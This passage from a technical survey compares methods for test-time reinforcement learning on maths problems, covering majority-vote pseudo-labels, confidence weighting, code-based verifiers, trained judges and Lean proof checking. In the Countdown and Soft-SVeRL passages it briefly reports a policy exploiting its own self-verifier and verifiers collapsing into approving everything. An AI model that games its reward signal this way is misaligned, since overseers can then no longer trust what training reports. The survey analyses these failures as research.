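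Two example questions make these rules easier to compare. On the *close question*, 64 rollouts give 26 votes to a wrong answer, 22 to the right one, and 16 spread across other answers. On the *decisive question*, the wrong answer gets 38 votes, the right one gets 19, and 7 are spread across other answers. If the model's probabilities match these counts, a new vote over 64 rollouts would pick the right answer about 28% of the time on the close question and 0.4% of the time on the decisive one. With the original votes, TTRL rewards the wrong answer on both.

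### Early stopping, frozen labels and easy questions

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to keep Qwen2.5-Math-7B from collapsing on DAPO. The simplest was to stop when accuracy peaks. They held out 1% of the problems, about 170, with their correct answers, and picked the step at which the model did best on them. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best at that step, so almost any labelled set of mathematics problems can be used to decide when to stop.

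Early stopping needs some correct answers, and it protects only against collapse. If the model settles on a wrong answer to one test question, its accuracy on 170 other labelled questions may not change. For a test set as small as AIME 2024, the operator would also need almost six times as many labelled questions as test questions.

The second method trains on labels frozen from the starting model's votes, which removes the incentive to collapse to a single answer. Suppose the starting model's majority answer is 1 on 2 of 100 questions. If the model later answers 1 to everything, it earns an average reward of 0.02, whereas it would earn the full reward of 1 if the labels came from its current votes.

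The disadvantage of freezing the labels is that they can't improve with the model. This made little difference to performance in Shafayat and colleagues' runs, but Wilson and colleagues found the original model's votes a much weaker training signal than the current model's. The second result covers a single update rather than a whole run, and the two studies used different models, so it's unclear how much freezing hurts performance. Freezing also makes the first vote final, so on the close question the right answer has a single 28% chance of becoming the label for the entire run.

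The third method was to train on only the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues chose these problems either by the starting model's accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers, or by its vote share, which doesn't. Neither subset led to collapse, and the model performed about as well as one trained with correct answers on all of DAPO.

Selecting questions by vote share removes those the model is unsure about but keeps those it gets confidently wrong. The operator also still has to answer the removed hard questions at inference time. Training on easy questions may still help with those, since the improvements in Wilson and colleagues' runs carried over to held-out problems.

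### Watching the vote with TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to act on a question while its correct answer still has votes. The algorithm tracks each question's vote share and its flip rate, which is the fraction of the last five steps in which the majority answer changed. Once the flip rate exceeds 0.3, which takes two changes in five steps, the algorithm permanently marks the question as contested.

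The first rule weakens the update on a question while its majority answer is unstable. The weight is 1 minus half the flip rate. If the vote share is above 60% while the flip rate is above 0.3, the algorithm also multiplies the weight by 0.7. For example, a question whose majority answer changed twice in the last five steps has a flip rate of 0.4, so with a vote share of 70% its weight is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. TTRL-Guard's final objective applies this weight to the question's loss. Applying it only to the rewards would have no effect, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation.

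The formula for this rule reduces the weight when the flip rate is high, although according to the abstract it does so when the flip rate falls. The update is therefore weakest while answers are still competing and returns to full strength once one dominates. By Hwang and colleagues' analysis, this reduces the role of luck but favours the right answer only if that answer already has the advantage.

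The second rule gives a small positive reward, through a second loss, to any minority answer with at least eight votes while the question's flip rate is above 0.3. The weight of this loss grows with the flip rate, up to a maximum of 0.3. On the close question, the majority answer would change in about 40% of steps at first, so the 22 correct rollouts would often earn this reward. A wrong runner-up would earn it just as easily, and Lin and colleagues found that weights above 0.3 lowered accuracy for that reason.

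The third rule skips a question's update 70% of the time if the question was contested at some point and its majority answer has since averaged more than half of the votes. It skips at most a quarter of the questions in any step. Skipping slows further movement towards right answers as well as wrong ones.

Lin and colleagues compared TTRL-Guard with TTRL, CoVerRL and SCOPE, which weights votes by confidence (Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues, 2025). The table gives each method's pass@1 in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, from five runs.

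| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVerRL | SCOPE | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.7 |

TTRL-Guard beat TTRL by 2 to 5 points on all three models. SCOPE did slightly better than TTRL-Guard on Llama and almost as well on Qwen3-4B, but fell just short of plain TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two thirds of TTRL-Guard's gain on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, about two and a half problems out of 30. The model started at 6.4% on that benchmark, far below the 30% to 70% range in which Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best.

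On MATH-500, Llama lost a substantial part of its correct responses on 60.2% of questions with TTRL and 28.0% with TTRL-Guard. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the category figures for TTRL conflict with its reported accuracy. The share of questions the model always got wrong was nearly the same, at 36.4% with TTRL and 35.2% with TTRL-Guard. TTRL-Guard therefore seems to preserve correct answers the model could already give more than it adds new ones.

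TTRL-Guard's accuracy also depends on its settings. Lin and colleagues varied the flip-rate threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, and accuracy varied by 2.5 points, more than TTRL-Guard's one-point lead over TTRL on that benchmark. They acknowledge that other datasets may need different settings, but finding those settings would require correct answers.

The decisive question gets almost no protection. Its majority answer would change in fewer than 1% of steps, so the algorithm would almost certainly never mark it as contested. The minority reward would then stay off, and the algorithm would skip no updates. A separate rule lowers the weight of an uncontested question to 0.85 once its average vote share passes 60%, but the rule applies at most five times.

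### Weighting the votes by confidence

SCOPE can change the pseudo-label itself. It splits each rollout into steps at blank lines and scores each token by how sharply the model's probability is concentrated. The score is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most probable tokens:

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(j)$$

This is nearly the self-certainty measure that Intuitor uses as a reward, restricted to the top $k$ tokens. For the four-token vocabulary described earlier, the confident distribution scores 3.46 and the hesitant one 1.51. SCOPE averages the scores within each step, then across steps, and uses the result to weight that rollout's vote.

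An answer with fewer votes wins if its average confidence is high enough to make up the difference. To win, the right answer must have an average confidence 1.18 times that of the wrong one on the close question, and twice that of the wrong one on the decisive question. Actual differences in confidence may be too small for that, as they were for PaLM in the 2022 work on self-consistency.

SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and labels each one separately, using a weighted vote over a random sample drawn with replacement from all the rollouts. Each rollout earns a reward for matching its subgroup's label. With eight subgroups, 64 responses per sample and equal confidences, the right answer to the close question would be the label in about two subgroups, while the right answer to the decisive question would almost never be the label in any of them.

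The algorithm chooses the subgroup size automatically by balancing the share of rollouts that match their subgroup's label against the number of distinct labels, with more weight on the share of matching rollouts.

Weiqin Wang and colleagues tested SCOPE on four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and the same four mathematics benchmarks. Its average lead over TTRL ranged from 1.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 4.4 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On AIME 2024, they also tested each part without the other:

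| Model | TTRL | Confidence only | Subgroups only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.5 | 16.7 | 20.4 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.1 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 52.7 |

Confidence weighting alone added less than a point for either model, although it seems to have made the labels more accurate. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 25.4% of TTRL's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 29.6% for SCOPE with a single large group and 30.7% for the full method, which still left more than two thirds of the labels wrong. SCOPE's benefit for this model therefore came largely from rewarding more than one answer.

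### Withholding the reward

In selective-complementary reinforcement learning (SCRL), Yan and colleagues use an answer as a positive label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They require a clear lead because of how GRPO normalizes rewards. If a fraction $f$ of the rollouts earns a reward of 1, each of those rollouts has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, so the weakest majorities produce the strongest push per rollout.

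SCRL also identifies answers to penalize. An answer becomes a negative label if it has less than 12.5% of the votes and its rollouts have at least average token entropy for that question. The entropy condition is there to spare rare answers that the model reached with confidence. The reward for a rollout with answer $a$ is

$$r = p(a)\,\mathbb{1}[a = y^+] + \left(p(a) - 0.125\right)\mathbb{1}[a \in \mathcal{N}^-] - 0.1\left(\bar H(a) - \bar H\right)$$

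Here $p(a)$ is the share of the votes for answer $a$, $y^+$ is the positive label if there is one, and $\mathcal{N}^-$ is the set of negative labels. $\bar H(a)$ is the average entropy of the rollouts that gave $a$, and $\bar H$ is the average over all rollouts.

On the close question, the wrong answer leads by only 6 points, so no answer gets a positive label. The stray answers can still get negative labels, which makes both leading answers more likely. On the decisive question, the wrong answer has 59% of the votes and a 30-point lead, so it gets a reward.

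The weights can still change when the label is withheld. In the eight-answer TTRL example, 204 leads by exactly 12.5 percentage points and each stray answer has exactly 12.5% of the answers, so there are no positive or negative labels. Only the small entropy term remains, but GRPO's normalization scales it up to full size, so the model's confidence alone determines the update.

With 64 rollouts per question, SCRL beat TTRL across five benchmarks by an average of 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the 7.9-point gain comes from Minerva, a set of science problems on which TTRL became unstable and never got above 10.8%, while SCRL reached 43.1%. On the other four benchmarks, SCRL's lead averaged 1.9 points. Its lead on AIME 2025 depended on the threshold for a positive label. SCRL scored 22.8% with the chosen threshold, but about 19%, the same as TTRL, with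 a threshold of 25%.

When Yan and colleagues removed the negative labels, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on AIME 2025, the hardest test, fell from 8.4% to 1.2%, lower than when they removed any other part of the method. They report that the negative labels were almost always accurate, but this is fairly easy to achieve because a question has only one right answer and most rare answers are wrong.

SCRL also preserved more of the model's correct answers than TTRL did. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 with each method, then sampled 16 responses to each AMC question. The share of questions with at least one correct response was 67.5% before training, 54.2% after TTRL and 60.2% after SCRL.

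Strict thresholds can also withhold too many positive labels. On Minerva, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 33.5% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues explain that few questions got a positive label because the small model's answers varied widely and equivalent forms of the same answer split the vote.

Another comparison sets SCRL against RESTRAIN, which gives partial credit to several answers and penalizes rollouts that are overconfident or inconsistent with the rest. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCRL scored higher than RESTRAIN on AIME 2024 (21.9% against 16.7%) but lower on AMC (36.1% against 40.0%). RESTRAIN's figures come from its own paper, so differences in setup may explain some of the gaps.

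Two related methods limit the updates without changing the chosen answer. SPINE, in Yan and colleagues' summary, updates only the high-entropy tokens where the reasoning could branch. Wang, Wang and colleagues designed PC-Dr.DPO to correct for unlucky votes, and it makes smaller updates where the vote is split.

### Support among similar derivations

Mehrish and Vascon also use the written reasoning. Their method, CoRE, treats the 64 rollouts as a network in which only rollouts with the same answer are linked. The strength of a link depends on how similar the two texts are:

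$$A_{ij} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{1 + \cos(h_i, h_j)}{2}$$

The vector $h_i$ records how often each sequence of four characters appears in rollout $i$, with common sequences counting for less. CoRE then strengthens links between rollouts with a high average log-probability per token.

Every rollout starts with the same weight. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies each rollout's weight by its support from the other rollouts, relative to the average support, until the weights stop changing. The answer with the greatest total weight becomes the pseudo-label. Rollouts earn graded rewards according to their support, and questions with a more coherent winning group get larger updates.

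Because the starting weights are equal, each answer begins with weight in proportion to its votes. Mehrish and Vascon derive how large an advantage a minority needs to win anyway. Suppose $n$ rollouts give the right answer and a larger number $m$ give the same wrong one. The right answer wins if

$$\frac{c^*}{c_w} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}\; e^{-\delta/\tau}$$

where $c^*$ and $c_w$ measure how similar the derivations are within each group. The average log-probability per token is higher by $\delta$ for the right rollouts, and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 0.25.

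With 8 right rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the right derivations would have to be 3.3 times as similar to one another as the wrong ones if confidence were equal. This similarity measure can't give a ratio above 1.8, because its vectors have no negative entries and link strengths therefore range from 0.55 to 1. A difference in confidence has to make up the rest. Mehrish and Vascon report a confidence gap that multiplies the required ratio by about 0.29, which brings it just below 1.

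That factor implies a gap of about 0.31 per token. Yan and colleagues measured entropy differences of only 0.03 to 0.08 between right and wrong rollouts of Qwen2.5-3B, depending on the benchmark. Average entropy equals average negative log-probability in expectation, so the two gaps are comparable. A gap as small as theirs would lower the threshold only to between 2.4 and 3.0, and the right answer would still lose. The models differ, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the size of the gap.

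Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE gained 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for the majority vote. In the three cases the paper plots, CoRE reached TTRL's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

CoRE did not consistently beat the vote. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest model before training, CoRE scored 42.8% on AIME 2024 against 46.7% for the vote, and it was slightly worse on average over the six benchmarks. The reported standard deviations across seeds are also questionable. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on the two hardest levels of MATH-500, they are identical in all eight pairs of cells, which is very unlikely for separate experiments.

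### A decisive wrong majority

The rules differ on the close question, where the right answer still wins some votes, but most of them do what TTRL does on the decisive question.

| Rule | Close question (26 wrong, 22 right) | Decisive question (38 wrong, 19 right) |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Rewards the wrong answer | Rewards the wrong answer |
| TTRL-Guard | Weakens the update and often gives the right answer a small reward | Rewards the wrong answer at almost full strength |
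| SCOPE | Rewards the right answer in about two of eight subgroups | Almost always rewards only the wrong answer |
| SCRL | Gives no positive label | Rewards the wrong answer |
| CoRE | Rewards the right answer if its combined lead in similarity and confidence exceeds 1.19 | Requires a lead of 2.06 |

The calculations in this table would be the same if the words "right" and "wrong" were swapped. On a question where the right answer has 26 votes and a wrong one has 22, SCOPE would reward the wrong answer in about two of eight subgroups, and CoRE would choose it if the rollouts that produced it were confident enough. Overruling the majority therefore raises label accuracy only if the replacement answers are right more often than the majority answers they replace, and checking this requires information beyond the model's own outputs.

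SCOPE, SCRL and CoRE all assume that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Yan and colleagues support this with lower average entropy for right rollouts, such as 0.208 against 0.288 for wrong ones on AIME 2024. But these averages pool all questions, and right rollouts come mostly from easier ones, on which the model is probably more certain. To choose between two answers to the same question, these methods need the right one to come with more confidence. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that confidence fails as a signal when wrong answers are systematically overconfident. Training can also weaken the signal, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues saw with Qwen3-4B's stated confidence.

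CoRE also assumes that right derivations resemble one another more than wrong ones do, but wrong derivations can be just as similar if they share a mistake. In Shen and colleagues' example of a function's domain, rollouts that wrongly require a positive denominator would probably be worded similarly, and CoRE's similarity measure compares wording rather than logic.

TTRL-Guard treats a changing majority answer as the sign of danger, so it misses misconceptions the model holds from the start. Freezing labels and selecting easy questions by vote share both assume that the starting model is usually right when its rollouts agree. This is reasonable for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on much of DAPO, but not for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost none of the majority answers were ever correct.

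Even a perfect rule for choosing among the sampled answers would leave some questions unsolved. In Shen and colleagues' AMC test of the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, such a rule would correct all 9 questions on which the right answer was outvoted. On the 4 questions for which the model never sampled a right answer, the best the rule could do is reward none of the answers.

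## Rewards checked by something outside the model

When a wrong answer leads the right one by 38 votes to 19, the votes alone give no reason to overrule the majority, but a check outside the model can. If an outside procedure decides whether a response is right, the reward doesn't depend on how many other rollouts agree, so training can't raise it just by making the rollouts alike. Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter this way, but its tasks are already programs. A test question in ordinary language first has to be turned into something a program can check, usually by a language model.

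### Running code on each rollout

Liao and colleagues add Python to TTRL's vote in a method called T³RL. The model samples 64 rollouts as before, and the algorithm then treats each one as follows:

1. A second language model, the *verifier*, reads the question and the rollout and writes a short Python program to compute the answer.
2. An isolated environment runs the program.
3. If the output matches the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as verified.
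4. A verified rollout gets $\omega$ votes, and any other rollout gets one.

The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the rest of the loop is the same as in TTRL. With $\omega = 5$, the right answer wins the question with 38 wrong votes and 19 right ones if at least five more right rollouts than wrong ones pass the check. On the closer question from the previous section, with 26 wrong votes and 22 right ones, a margin of two is enough.

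In the main experiments, the verifier is Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model that solves only 1.7% of AIME problems by itself. It is instructed to distrust the written reasoning, recompute the answer from the question where possible, and avoid printing a fixed value. Only the program's final output counts, so the check is more like a second attempt at the question than an inspection of the first attempt.

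The verifier judged rollouts from three models correctly 73% to 75% of the time. For two of the three, fewer than 40% of the rollouts that passed were correct. Together with the share of correct rollouts that passed, these figures imply that only about a fifth of all rollouts were correct, so a verifier that rejected everything would have been right about 80% of the time. Passing the check still roughly doubles the chance that a rollout is correct, which justifies giving it extra votes but not discarding every rollout that fails. Liao and colleagues found that weighting verified rollouts by 2, 5 or 10 gave similar results, while counting only verified rollouts was less reliable.

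T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models (1 to 4 billion parameters) and three benchmarks. The average gain was 2.8 percentage points on AIME 2024, 2.5 on AMC and 1.7 on MATH-500, but many of the individual gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The largest gain, from 15.8% to 20.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME, equals 1.5 of the benchmark's 30 problems.

Liao and colleagues conclude that harder questions benefit more. This is true of relative gains, but on MATH-500 the gains in percentage points vary less with difficulty. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the check added 0.2 points on each of the two easiest levels, where TTRL already scored 95% and 88%. It added 2.3 points on each of the next two levels and 2.0 on the hardest.

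The table below shows how much of the gain depends on the separate verifier. In the middle column, the model being trained writes the programs itself. The figures are pass@1 on AIME 2024, in percent.

| Model | TTRL | T³RL, model checks itself | T³RL, separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

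For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, nearly all the gain remains when the model writes its own checks. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a verifier that judged the rollouts without using the Python interpreter still achieved half of the total improvement, raising accuracy to 18.3%.

When the model answering the questions called Python in its rollouts and the algorithm voted on the results, accuracy fell below that of plain TTRL. Liao and colleagues explain that mistakes in using the tool then mix with mistakes in reasoning, and the vote amplifies both.

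The check worked much better on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. If A says "B is a knave" and B says "A and I are different", the verifier writes the two statements as logical constraints. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying them, returns that A is a knave and B a knight. On puzzles with two characters, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T³RL. The statements convert to constraints almost word for word, so the verifier probably has fewer chances to make an error than it does on a competition problem.

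### A judge trained on labelled questions

The corrective method in *TRUER* gets its outside information from correct answers to questions other than the test questions, rather than from running code. Shen and colleagues train a judge, which they call a *rectifier*, on labelled questions, then freeze it and use it to correct the vote on other questions. For MATH-500, they set aside 130 of the 500 questions with their answers and adapted the model to the remaining 370. For AMC 2023, they trained most of their rectifiers on AMC 2024 questions, in one case on only 20. For AIME 2024, they used the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Unlike TTRL, TRUER therefore needs labelled data.

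The rectifier is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. It reads a question and one solution, writes a short justification and gives a score $s$ from 0 to 9. Its training reward is

$$R = 1 - 2\left(\frac{s}{9} - c\right)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, with 0.1 subtracted if the justification contradicts the score. A score of 9 earns 1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one.

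Cases in which the right answer loses the vote matter most but are rare. Of the 3,648 solutions available for training the MATH-500 rectifier, 153 reached a right answer outside the majority and 440 reached a wrong majority answer. Shen and colleagues gave the first group a weight of 8.9 in the training loss and the second a weight of 3.1, compared with about 0.3 for the other solutions.

During adaptation, the rectifier scores one solution that gives the majority answer. A score of 5 or more makes that answer the pseudo-label. If the score is lower, the rectifier checks the second most common answer. If that also fails, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and the question adds nothing to the policy gradient.

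TRUER beat TTRL in all nine combinations of model, benchmark and rectifier. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained only 0.8 points, from 69.6% with TTRL to 70.5% with TRUER, but even training with correct answers reached only 70.9%. On AMC, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 49.5% to 60.2%, and its coverage, the share of questions to which it could produce a right answer, rose from 50% to 75%. Training with correct answers reached 88.2% accuracy.

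In a replay of the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run, covering 2,880 visits to questions, the rectifier replaced 48 wrong labels with right ones and withheld 357 wrong labels and 99 right ones. It therefore corrected the vote mainly by cancelling updates. With TRUER, the number of wrong responses that earned a reward fell by 73%, and the number of correct rewards fell by 2%. Requiring the majority answer to lead by ten votes would have removed 75% of the rewards for wrong responses and 6% of the correct rewards, without using any labels.

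The contribution of the labels themselves is less certain. On AMC, Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.2% with a 4-billion-parameter rectifier that had never trained on labelled questions, and 59.4% with the trained one. On AIME 2024, training added 1.8 points for the larger rectifier and 2.5 for the smaller one, which did worse than plain TTRL when untrained. These are single runs, and the hardware setup differed between the versions. Some of TRUER's gain probably comes from using a larger model to judge a smaller one.

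The rectifier can reject a wrong majority answer without finding the right one. On one question, the correct answer was 501, but no rollout had given it. The rectifier correctly rejected the majority answer, 2, and then accepted the runner-up, 1, with the highest possible score. On another question, it rejected the same wrong majority answer on all eight visits but never found a replacement, and the model still got the question wrong at the end.

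### Self-verification on Countdown

He et al. argue that external rewards may avoid the rise and fall they saw with rewards based on votes and confidence, and they test one reward they class as external. The task is Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 45 from 3, 7 and 8 with (8 + 7) × 3. The model has to search for such an expression, but checking it takes only one line of arithmetic. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these problems and tested them on 1,000 others.

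The reward came from the model itself. After the model wrote a solution, a second prompt asked it whether the solution was correct, and its yes-or-no answer set the reward. He et al. also had a program that could evaluate each expression exactly, but the published reward accuracy shows that the program didn't supply this reward. The program's rewards would have been 100% accurate, whereas the measured accuracy dropped around step 200 and then recovered to a little over 50%. He et al. attribute the drop to the policy trying to exploit the verifier.

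Both models still scored higher on the held-out problems than with the trajectory-level entropy reward, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. He et al. conclude that self-verification is a stronger signal and resists reward hacking. However, the evidence comes from one task, on which checking is unusually easy. The runs lasted about 500 to 600 steps, which may be too short to show a collapse, since training on the vote with the most stable settings took roughly 1,000 steps to collapse in their earlier experiments.

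They also argue that a program that evaluates arithmetic, runs code or checks proofs is equally reliable however capable the model becomes. This is true of such a program but not of a verdict from the model being trained. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how training on such verdicts can fail through "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves almost every response. The verifier shares the generator's biases, as in CoVerRL. It also shares the generator's weights, so an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the verdicts more lenient, and the training algorithm doesn't favor the first.

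### AlphaProof and the Lean proof assistant

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a proof checker, not a model, to decide whether an answer is right. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose *kernel*, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if every step follows. AlphaProof builds a proof one command at a time. A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next command, and a search algorithm explores many sequences of them.

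Its test-time reinforcement learning shares a name with TTRL but differs in nearly every other respect. For one hard problem, AlphaProof goes through these steps:

1. Gemini, Google's language model, writes variants of the problem in Lean, such as simpler cases, generalizations and intermediate results. A separate program produces others by altering the assumptions or the goal.
2. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more, over up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.
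3. The system repeatedly tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem.
4. Training updates the network only on proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified, and discards failed attempts.

If 64 attempts all contained the same invalid step, a vote would count them as unanimous agreement. Here, the verifier rejects them all, and the network learns nothing from them. Training could therefore stall on a problem that is too hard for the system, but some of the easier variants are within its reach, and success on those gradually improves the network. False variants can be useful too, because a verified disproof is also training data. Gemini's mistakes in writing variants therefore waste computation but can't lead the network to learn an invalid proof.

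Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 from the Putnam undergraduate competition, all already stated in Lean. The table gives the percentage solved for each average amount of computation per problem. A TPU is Google's chip for machine learning.

| Method | Compute per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
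| Search only | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Even the smaller training budget is 100 times the largest search budget, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of learning from that of more computation.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of test-time training on each. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and the right one was always among them. AlphaProof then narrowed these down by disproving candidates, regardless of how often Gemini had proposed each one. In ten-minute searches, it eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates on one problem and 98% on another, but only 7% on the hardest.

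*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two later Lean-based systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, and a third performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. But formal proof is no longer necessary for results at that level. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, enough for gold, from a system that writes, checks and refines its proofs entirely in natural language. The system relies on extensive search and on models trained before the competition.

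### Compute costs

Each program T³RL uses as a check takes about 49 milliseconds to run, less than 1% of training time. Writing the programs takes more compute, so with 64 rollouts per question T³RL used 61% more tokens than TTRL and took 26% longer. With only 16 rollouts, T³RL used 60% fewer tokens than TTRL did with 64 and still scored higher on AIME 2024, 20.0% against 15.8%. Liao and colleagues don't report TTRL with 16 rollouts, so part of that saving may be possible without any check.

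The same tool check can also be used without training, to weight a vote among 16 rollouts. This vote scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, 51.5% on AMC and 65.5% on MATH-500, while single responses after T³RL scored 20.8%, 50.9% and 74.6%. Training improved accuracy only on MATH-500, but it also cut the tokens needed for each later answer from about 96,000 to 1,630. That reduction matters only if the user has many similar questions to answer afterwards.

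TRUER took 24% longer per update than TTRL for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, not counting the extra GPU that runs the rectifier or the rectifier's training. Across five settings, TRUER's adaptation used 1.1 to 2.8 times as many GPU-hours as TTRL's. When Shen and colleagues gave TTRL the same number of GPU-hours, TRUER's lead for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC shrank from 3.3 points to 0.2. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the extra training made TTRL worse, and TRUER's lead grew to 12.7 points.

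AlphaProof uses far more compute than TRUER. TRUER's run on 40 AMC questions with Qwen3-1.7B took 27 GPU-hours, or about 40 GPU-minutes per question, while AlphaProof's larger budget is 12,000 TPU-hours per problem. AlphaProof's training before deployment took another 80,000 TPU-days, and translating problems into Lean for that training took about 100,000 TPU-days. The chips and the difficulty of the problems differ, but not by enough to account for the gap.

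### Errors that an outside check misses

A check has to match the form of the answer. Python can confirm a number, but not an essay or a written proof. Lean can check a proof only in areas where its library has the necessary definitions. At the 2024 IMO, a different system handled the geometry problem in place of AlphaProof because the library lacked basic concepts of olympiad geometry. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, one of which took experts more than a day to state in Lean.

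A program can also repeat the error it is supposed to detect. On Shen and colleagues' question about the domain of $\sqrt{x-1}/(x-2)$, a verifier that wrongly required a positive denominator would write a program to find the first integer with $x \ge 1$ and $x - 2 > 0$. The program would run without error and print 3, so every rollout with that wrong answer would get five votes instead of one. The interpreter guarantees only that the computation is right. A weak verifier may also write a program that computes nothing. When Liao and colleagues used a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, it often copied the rollout's answer into a print command, and T³RL with that verifier averaged 14.3% over the three benchmarks, compared with 15.7% for TTRL.

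With Lean, errors can enter when the problem is translated into a formal statement. Suppose a problem concerns numbers that are less than 2 or greater than 3, and the translation says "and" instead of "or". No number satisfies both conditions, so any conclusion about such numbers follows, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of a claim that is false for the original problem. Hubert and colleagues found statements with contradictory assumptions, and others that could be disproved, in a published benchmark of formal problems. Experts wrote the Lean versions of the 2024 IMO problems by hand. The automatic translator, tested on 50 representative IMO problems, got 60% right on the first attempt, but only a third of those in combinatorics. Its mistakes do little harm in training, because any valid statement is good practice. But when it mistranslates a question someone wants answered, Lean can't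 detect the mistake, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.
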